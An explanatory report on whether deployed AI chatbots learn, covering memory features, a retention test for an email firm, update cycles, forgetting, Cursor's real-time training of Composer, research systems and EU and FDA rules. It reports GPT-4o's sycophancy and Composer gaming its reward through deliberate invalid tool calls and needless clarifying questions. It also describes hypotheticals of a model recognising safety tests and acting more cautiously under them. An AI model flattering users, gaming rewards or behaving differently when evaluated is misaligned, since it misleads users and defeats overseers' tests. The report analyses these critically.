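Memory also fails fairly often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and for staying current from 52.2% to 75.1%. Even on these tests, which OpenAI designed, the new system fell short in 25% to 29% of cases.

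Claude's current memory design dates from 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). By default it doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion, and it never saves some information, including financial account numbers. Memory is on by default for individual customers, but off for organisations on Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on.

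Gemini's memory was also on by default when Google launched it in Britain, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Google explains that to delete a fact Gemini picked up from a connected app such as Gmail, the user has to delete every chat that mentions the fact and disconnect the app, because either source could supply it again.

These features can make answers inconsistent across a firm. Suppose an employee in set-up A told the chatbot that the refund period was 45 days, and it saved this. Her drafts might offer 45 days while a colleague's offer 14, even though both use the same model. Her manager might struggle to find out why. In organisations that use Claude, owners can't view or edit an employee's memories in the product, and the system doesn't log the employee's edits to them, though data exports include the memories. The firm could put the refund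 policy in a shared document and tell staff to keep memory off for customer work.

Set-ups B and C normally avoid this problem. The firm's software sends each email to the model, so the model receives only the context the software supplies. Information carries over from one email to the next only if the firm or its supplier has added a way to store it.

### A four-step test

The email firm can find out what its system retains by telling it something false, such as a wrong refund period, and checking where the claim later appears. The firm should use a test copy so that no customer receives the false information. It should also remove the real refund period from the copy's documents, because the model may otherwise answer from them instead of from what the tester said.

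The tester first asks, "How many days do customers have to request a refund?" in ten new chats and records the answers. These show what the model says when nobody has told it anything. The tester then opens another chat, writes "The refund period is now 45 days", and asks the original question again in four places:

1. in the same chat;
2. in a new chat with memory on;
3. in a new chat with memory off;
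4. from another person's account.

The tester must use the same wording each time and must not mention 45 days, because a question such as "Is the refund period still 45 days?" puts the number in the context.

| Where the tester asks | If the answer is 45 days | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Same chat | The statement is in the context, so this shows nothing about lasting learning | The statement may have dropped out of a long context, or the model ignored it |
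| New chat, memory on | The software probably saved the statement or found it in a past chat | The software didn't save it or didn't retrieve it this time |
| New chat, memory off | Something other than the user's memory supplied it, such as a shared document, an agent's notes or, less likely, changed weights | The result in the previous row, if it was 45 days, probably came from memory |
| Another account | A shared store, a public page or changed weights may have supplied it | There is no sign that the statement has reached other users |

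A product with personal memory would normally answer "45 days" only in the first two places, and a product without it only in the first. The model's own assurances that it is learning aren't evidence. Riemer and Peter point out that AI systems often confidently describe themselves as learning systems, and a system can reply "Thanks, I'll remember that" whether or not the software has saved anything.

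An answer of 45 days from another account doesn't prove that the weights changed, because some systems share one store among all users. A tester can then send the question to the same version of the model with nothing else in the context. If the model still says 45 days far more often than it did before the test, changed weights become a serious possibility. A firm that runs a model on its own computers can check directly by comparing checksums of the weights file from before and after the test. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the two checksums match, the weights in that file are the same.

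The test can't rule out later training. If the developer collects the conversation and uses it to train a new version, that version could in principle repeat the refund period months later.

### What can distort the result

A model can give different answers to the same question by chance. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran an agent with no memory four times on each of 97 customer-service tasks. It succeeded at least once on 13 tasks, but all four times on only three. On three others, it failed three times and then succeeded on the fourth attempt. Someone who saw only these last three tasks would probably have concluded that the agent had learned from its mistakes, although it kept nothing from one attempt to the next.

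The remedy is to repeat each step. If the model answers 45 days by chance in 5% of chats, the probability of getting that answer at least once in ten chats is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but getting it eight times out of ten would be almost impossible by chance. Repetition also makes it less likely that a tester will overlook a memory feature that works. If the feature works 75% of the time, it will fail in one new chat out of four, but the probability that it fails in all of three chats is less than 2%. Using an unusual number, such as 43 days, would make a correct answer by chance less likely.

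Web search can supply an answer that seems to come from memory. For instance, the firm's public website might already mention 45 days for a Christmas promotion. The tester should turn search off or choose a fact that appears nowhere online.

The provider might also switch model versions between steps without the tester noticing. Running all the steps on one day and recording the version name makes this less likely to affect the result. The tester can also ask a control question each time about something they never mentioned, such as how long delivery takes. If those answers change too, the cause is probably something other than the statement about refunds.

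The tester should repeat the second step the next day, because some effects take time to appear. An older version of Claude's memory updated within 24 hours, and OpenAI warns that changes and deletions in ChatGPT's memory can take a while to spread. A very long chat can distort the first step, because the software may replace earlier messages with a summary to save space. Tablan and colleagues cite research in which this kind of compression lost 60% of the facts.

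### Learning from feedback with fixed weights

*Learning on the Job* tested whether a system can improve while its weights stay the same, using the memoryless agent as the baseline. Tablan and colleagues used the banking tasks from τ-bench, a set of tests for customer service agents. In each task, the agent talks to a customer simulated by another model and can look up and change records in a database. It has to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

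The team compared three versions of the agent:

- The baseline could search the documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next.
- The second version found out after each conversation whether it had succeeded. It then wrote a short rule for a shared memory store, either recording what had worked or warning against what had failed.
- The third version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, much as an employee might see how a senior colleague resolved a case.

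The store began empty, and its rules took the form "WHEN the customer's situation is this, THEN do that". The agent could write to the store only after a conversation ended, so a confident mistake halfway through could not immediately become a rule. Each version did four rounds of all 97 tasks, finishing one round before starting the next.

The table shows the share of all conversations that ended in success. In the last row, each model could read the rules the other had written from corrections but could not add any.

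| Version | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Told whether it succeeded | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Given the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reading the other model's rules | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large went from nine successes in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 26 to 48. Only the store had changed, so this is good evidence that feedback can improve a system without training. Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's rules than with its own, presumably because Claude Sonnet 5 had solved more tasks and so had produced more working rules.

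Even with corrections, Mistral Large never solved 65 of the 97 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 never solved 35. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large could not do without memory, it solved 22 with corrections but only five when told only whether it had succeeded. After solving a task with corrections, it solved it again in the next round only 65% of the time. The version told only whether it had succeeded repeated its successes 88% of the time, but it had far fewer to repeat.

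The agent may have just stored the answers instead of learning how to do the job. After a failure, the third version copied the exact correct actions into its rule, and it later faced the same task again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer's words varied each time, and that a different model could use the rules. But the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so its improvement doesn't show that the rules help with new ones. Their own data suggest that the rules did not help much with new tasks. By the end of the first round, the store already held rules from most of the other tasks, yet success in that round was close to the baseline. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task depends on its own separate rule, which is plausible but untested.

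The experiment has other limits. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each version only once. The feedback was always correct, whereas a customer of the email firm might accept a wrong answer without complaint, and the agent would then record it as a success. Stored answers can still be very useful to a business that gets the same questions every day. But the email firm should test its system on questions that aren't in the store before claiming that it has learned the refund policy.

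### Whether a change of context counts as learning

Some writers reserve "learning" for changes to a model's weights. Transformer defines it that way and compares a chatbot with saved memories to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos. Riemer and Peter separate learning during training from learning during use, and argue that a chatbot with saved memories learns only during training. They point out that a user who corrects a chatbot can change the answers they get later, but not the answers other users get.

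Companies that sell these products use the word "learn" more loosely. OpenAI says memory helps ChatGPT "learn your preferences", and Google Cloud tells business customers in *Configure personalization and memory* how to let Gemini Enterprise "learn from your past conversations". Tablan and colleagues go further and claim that an agent learns continually even though its weights never change.

*Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, supports the wider meaning of learning. It describes the model's weights as "slow" weights and its context as "fast" ones, and argues that there is no good reason to restrict learning to either. Its training method improves both. Written feedback changes the context, which absorbs the details of a task, so the weights need to change less. On reasoning tasks, the method needed up to three times fewer examples than reinforcement learning on the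 weights alone. The model also stayed closer to its original behaviour and forgot less of its earlier training.

These results support changing both the context and the weights, but Tiwari and colleagues concede that changing the context alone usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. Their method also trains the weights, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do when it saves a note about a customer.

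Some experimental designs fall between the two. Google's Titans, which Transformer describes, adds a small memory module to a larger model. The module changes its own weights during use in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. A supplier could truthfully say such a system learns in the strict sense, so a buyer would need to ask whether the changes last beyond one conversation and whether they affect other customers.

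The consequences matter more than the choice of word. A wrong saved memory usually affects one user, who can delete it. A wrong rule in a shared store can affect every customer from the next email on, but staff can still find and remove it. A mistake in the weights affects everyone who uses that version, and there is no separate entry to delete. Transformer attributes to the computer scientist Yejin Choi the safety concern that tests done before release may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning afterwards. This concern also applies to a shared store. If the email firm's agent has written 200 new rules since its last test, the firm should test it again, even though the model is the same.

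## Finding out when and how the model is updated

The email firm's own tests show only what its system retains now. The firm has to find out from the supplier whether it will replace the model next month, or train the replacement on the firm's emails.

### The usual cycle

Most developers update a generative model in four steps:

1. They collect data, which may include new documents, work by paid experts and users' chats.
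2. They train a new version, usually starting from an existing one.
3. They freeze its weights and test it.
4. They release it, and customers use those same weights until another version replaces them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the freeze is easy to overlook. It lets testers examine the same model that customers will later use. Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that most language model providers release a new named version every few months.

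An employee's correction therefore takes a long time to reach the weights, if it reaches them at all. Suppose someone at the email firm changes "30 days" to "14 days" in a draft in March. A supplier that collects such edits might train on them in May, test the new version in June and release it in July. Until then the system will keep writing "30 days" unless somebody changes its context. Even the July version may get the firm's refund period wrong, because the same model serves other firms whose staff may have corrected their drafts to 30 days.

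Some suppliers sell a faster version of this cycle as continuous learning. Datawizz (2026), which helps companies build specialised language models, announced a product with that name. In its customer-support example, edits to suggested replies become training data about which reply is better, and a reopened ticket counts as a failure. The customer's team can then train an update and test it against recent traffic before releasing it. Datawizz describes "continuous" as "configurable, not always-on", though a buyer might take the name to mean that the weights change after every email.

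### What to look up for a product

Four pieces of information cover most of what a customer needs, but each can mislead.

| What to look up | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cut-off | The date at which the training data ends | An update can change the model's behaviour without moving the date, and web search can supply newer facts |
| Version name | Which model produces the replies | A general name may refer to different versions over time |
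| Change log | When the supplier changed the model, and what it chose to report | It may leave out small updates or changes to the surrounding software |
| Training policy | Whether the firm's text may go into a later version | The rules often differ between account types |

A model can change while its general name stays the same. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, but ChatGPT users saw the same name throughout. Developers often also offer business customers dated versions. For example, "GPT-4-0613" refers to one fixed model. A firm that uses a dated version can decide when to move to a newer one, at least until the supplier retires the version the firm is using.

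A product's name may also not show which model it is based on. Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, discovered that its Composer 2 model was a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor co-founder admitted that leaving this out of the announcement was a mistake, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). A customer who wants to know a model's knowledge cut-off may therefore have to ask how two companies trained it.

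The firm can check for itself whether an update has made things worse. It could keep 200 old emails with correct answers and run them through each new version. Suppose the old version gets 190 right and the new one 186. That drop of four could come from seven new mistakes and three fixed ones. A split of seven to three could easily arise by chance, so the lower total wouldn't justify rejecting the update. But if all seven new mistakes involve safety recalls, the firm should investigate before it switches.

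### Whether the supplier trains on chats

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat consumer and business accounts differently. The table gives their policies as they stood in late 2025.

| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone"; doesn't train on temporary chats | Doesn't train on business data by default, including data sent through its programming interface (API) |
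| Anthropic | Trains on new and resumed chats if the user's setting allows it | Doesn't train on data covered by its commercial terms by default |
| Google | May train on a sample of chats if the user keeps activity saving on; human reviewers read some of them | Doesn't train models for others on Workspace customers' data without permission |

These policies can change quickly. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until August 2025, when it announced that users would have to choose whether to allow this. For users who agree, it also extended the time it may keep their chats from 30 days to five years. A firm should read the current policy for its own type of account and note the date. It should also tell staff that giving a reply a thumbs up or down can send the conversation to the developer for training, even if the user has opted out.

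For the email firm, the type of account may matter more than the choice of AI company. In set-ups B and C, the firm's software normally reaches the model through a business account. In set-up A, an employee might paste a customer's email into a personal chatbot account, where the consumer policy applies. The firm could then supply training data even if it has a contract that forbids training.

Opting out keeps a chat from being used to train future versions of the model. It doesn't remove anything from a model the developer has already trained, and it doesn't turn off memory.

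### New training can overwrite old knowledge

Developers could in principle train a model on useful feedback from users immediately. One reason they don't is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the model learned earlier. Transformer reports that researchers first observed this in tiny models more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models.

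A toy model with two weights can show how it happens. The model scores emails and should give 1 if the customer is owed a refund and 0 if not. One weight applies to emails that mention a refund, and the other to emails that report a late parcel. The score is the sum of the weights that apply, and both weights start at 0.

1. The firm trains the model on emails that ask for a refund because a parcel is late. Both weights apply and the score should be 1, so training raises each weight to 0.5.
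2. The firm then trains it only on emails from customers who changed their minds after the refund period. These mention a refund but no late parcel. The score is 0.5 and should be 0, so training lowers the first weight to 0.
3. Late-parcel emails now score 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The model has lost half of what it learned in step 1, although the rule for late parcels never changed.

Weights of 0 and 1 would handle both kinds of email correctly. The model can reach them if the firm goes back to training on the first kind and keeps alternating between the two. The late-parcel score is 0.75 after one more round of each and 0.875 after another. Mixing old examples with new ones in this way is called replay.

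*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in a real language model by teaching it sets of facts one after another. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. Replaying some of the earlier material alongside each new set raised this to 84.8%. Even with replay, a model that learned all 3,000 facts in sequence recalled only 31.0% of them, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on all of them at once.

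IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two other approaches. One limits how much training can change the weights that matter for earlier tasks, and the other adds new capacity for new skills. Developers also train small add-on layers, called LoRA adapters, while the original weights stay frozen. According to Transformer, these adapters work for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

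Forgetting can also make a model less safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that later training could weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests, because both change the same weights. At the email firm, a model that trained every night on the day's replies might get better at answering delivery questions but become more likely to reveal another customer's address.

### Users can teach the wrong lesson

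Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. People often cite Tay as proof that a chatbot will learn whatever its users teach it.

The evidence for that is weaker than the story suggests. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter as people chatted with it, and it blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. But some of the worst messages were text that users had told Tay to repeat, which a program can do without learning anything. In its public explanation, Microsoft didn't say whether the conversations changed the model's weights, were stored for later replies or were just echoed. Tay does show that hostile users can quickly find a weakness in a public system, which is a good reason not to let them change a shared model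 directly.

Feedback from well-meaning users can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

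According to OpenAI, the ratings were only part of the cause. The update was an ordinary one that did well in the usual automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The email firm could make the same mistake if it used customer satisfaction as its only reward. A customer who gets a refund against policy will probably give the reply five stars. A model trained on those ratings could learn to grant more of these refunds, and the firm would lose money while its satisfaction figures improved.

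### Test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative shares Yejin Choi's concern that safety tests lapse if a model keeps learning after release. It illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months:

- It picks up hacking techniques from security researchers who have legitimate reasons to discuss them.
- It learns that people who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so it refuses less often.
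- It learns to recognise the style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously when it sees one.

These are thought experiments, and the initiative doesn't measure how quickly any of this would happen. The second is the most convincing because it assumes only a reward for satisfying users, and the GPT-4o update showed that such a reward can change a model's behaviour.

More frequent testing would help, but thorough testing takes time. If experts need two weeks to test a model and the developer releases a new version every five hours, the developer will have released 67 new versions by the time they finish. If the model also learns from the test conversations, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

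The initiative suggests that developers could log what a model learns, protect the parts of the model that matter for safety, and set a limit on how far the model may drift before it must be tested again. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. The drift limit would be hard to apply because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The limit would therefore have to be on behaviour, and checking that would require at least some testing anyway.

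Customers have a simpler reason to prefer fixed weights. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's news site that people trust today's AI partly because a model that worked yesterday should work today. A model that learned continuously might behave differently for different users. If a customer of the email firm complained about a reply, staff might not be able to reproduce it.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

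Cursor is the best-documented exception to the slow release cycle. It first used live feedback to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. In September 2025, according to Jain, the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

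Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, then:

**expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

At a 40% chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. At 10%, it is worth −0.15, so the model should not. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the benefit came from interrupting people less often.

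Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. People use the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training algorithm adjusts all of the model's weights.
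4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the new version shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it, and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor could release four or five versions a day. The speed also helps training, because feedback on a model's behaviour is most useful for improving that same version and becomes less useful after several updates.

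Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving different ones to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are small, though they could add up over many updates. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margins of error. If the percentages are relative changes, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to about 9.7%. Like the ratings for GPT-4o, these measures record what users did, and a user may keep code that contains a hidden defect.

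Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. One relied on the fact that Cursor originally threw out any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call. When the model was likely to fail a task, it learned to make an invalid call and so avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began asking clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. The reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward. An overseer who looked only at individual conversations might have approved of the questions, since users often welcome them.

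Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but harder to get away with, because real users complain when an agent doesn't do its job. That applies only to failures users notice. Enough people liked the flattery in GPT-4o's replies that it got through a user trial, so complaints can't be the only safeguard. The five-step description doesn't mention a person who approves each version. At that pace, people seem to oversee the tests, the reward and the overall trends, much as Google's engineers did with its advertising model.

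### Why this is still training in batches

Each version of Composer has fixed weights while people use it, so a programmer's instruction to stop using a certain library affects only that conversation. The programmer's reaction is a small part of the billions of tokens that together affect the next version, which goes to every user.

Composer therefore doesn't remember an individual's correction. The next version might use that library slightly less for everyone, or slightly more if most other people liked it.

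The cycle also lets Cursor test a version and decide not to release it, which it could not do if the model learned within a conversation. A supplier that advertises a model as always learning should be able to say how often it changes the weights, what tests come before each change and whether it can go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the weights).

The five-hour figure is reliable only for March 2026, and it is unclear whether the cycle still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes other training methods and doesn't mention live updates, but Cursor may still have been making them. Since July, Cursor's customers have also been able to use Grok 4.5, which SpaceX's AI division trained with Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in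 August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and had renamed the product Grok Build by 1 December (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*).

### Research on models that keep learning

Researchers are working on models that can absorb new information after release without a full round of retraining. One difficulty is that training a model on a short document teaches it surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to solve this by having a model write its own training material. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

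1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the statements.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers reward the model for writing the statements that led to the best answers, so it gets better at writing them.

The team tested a model with about 7 billion weights:

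| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after SEAL | 47.0% |

The model learned to teach itself about as well as the much larger GPT-4.1 could teach it. On a set of visual puzzles, 72.5% of SEAL's attempts to adapt the model worked, compared with 20% before the training. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers chose them because the model could solve them with the right settings.

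SEAL still forgets earlier material: when Zweiger and colleagues gave it one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse. It is also slow, because testing one set of statements takes 30 to 45 seconds. A training round with 50 passages and five sets of statements for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. The method also needs questions with known answers, which a new refund policy doesn't come with.

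Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested learning during use more directly in *CLaaS*. Their system collects an agent's conversations, trains a small add-on to the model in the background, and loads the new weights while the agent keeps working. The agent had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them and adapted as the agent improved.

After 100 scenarios, the agent followed its rules in 75.2% of cases, compared with 27.2% without any adaptation and 24.1% when it could only read earlier examples in its context. The trained agent also forgot roughly half as much as the one that relied on context. Hostile conversations made the model more resistant, which is almost the reverse of the popular story about Tay. The difference is that the attacker had no control over the reward, because a separate checking program decided whether the agent had followed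 the rules.

The email firm would need a similarly trustworthy judge, which is much harder to build for a disputed refund. Fallah and colleagues' system is also a prototype that they tried on one fairly small model and one kind of task. Reusing old conversations helped up to a point, but with one of the training algorithms, performance collapsed when the system kept them too long.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) changed the design of the model itself. Some parts of their model, Hope, update quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. According to IBM, Hope beat a standard model on tests of language and common sense but did not solve forgetting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit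 less". The largest version had 1.3 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in a leading commercial model, and Google didn't test whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings.

*In-Cell Learning* addresses the problem that test results can stop applying once a model is updated. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. If two neighbouring values are 0.20 and 0.30, training can move a weight from 0.20 to 0.23 and rounding will still return it to 0.20. The method keeps every change small enough for rounding to undo and stores the changes in a separate file. Removing that file restores exactly the model that the developer tested.

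On published models, the method stored 83–99% of a collection of real facts. But Liu and colleagues found that the model got worse at learning new material as updates accumulated. In one run, its score on each newly taught set of facts fell from 0.761 for the first to 0.376 for the last. They also say that the original test results don't apply to the updated model, because it behaves differently. A firm could use the method to undo a bad update reliably, but it would still have to test every update.

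### Forecasts of continual learning

Opinions differ on how soon such methods will work in large commercial models. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that developers wouldn't solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed, according to Transformer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

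Part of the disagreement is about whether the weights need to change. A new employee may take six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it might become just as useful without any change to its weights. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects that larger systems will make the result indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel argues against this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A model can attempt the same coding task thousands of times, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election, so a model would have to learn such work from a few real attempts. Patel thinks a context that keeps growing with every user's experience would become unmanageable, so he expects that the lessons will have to go back into the weights. He also claims that the computing power developers use to serve users does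 almost nothing to improve their models. That is too strong, because developers train on some consumer chats and Cursor built its updates on them. But he is right that an ordinary model doesn't learn from a job while doing it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models and was probably still far off. The work published since then falls short of Douglas's prediction. Cursor's method is fast retraining, and the research systems are small or still forget. A company could have better unpublished results, and "satisfying" is vague enough that both sides might claim to have been right.

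### Rules for systems that change after release

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's introduction describes adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" makes this optional. A chatbot with frozen weights can still be an AI system under the Act, so meeting the definition isn't evidence that a supplier's product learns.

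For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data for its later operation. Suppose a hiring system rejects most applicants from one town and then learns from the records of the people the company hired. Those records would include few successful employees from that town, so the system might reject even more applicants from there.

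The Act also normally requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. These duties will start with the rest of the high-risk rules. The Act doesn't ban learning after release, but a developer who can't say beforehand how a system might change will find it hard to use this exception.

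The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

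For example, a company whose software detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans before any hospital receives it. Using the same software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a separate application.

The email firm could put a similar arrangement into its contract. For example, the supplier could install a new version without approval if that version gets at least 190 of the firm's 200 test emails right and makes no mistakes about product recalls. The firm would have to approve any other update first, and the supplier would keep the previous version available for 30 days in case the new one caused problems that the test emails didn't reveal.
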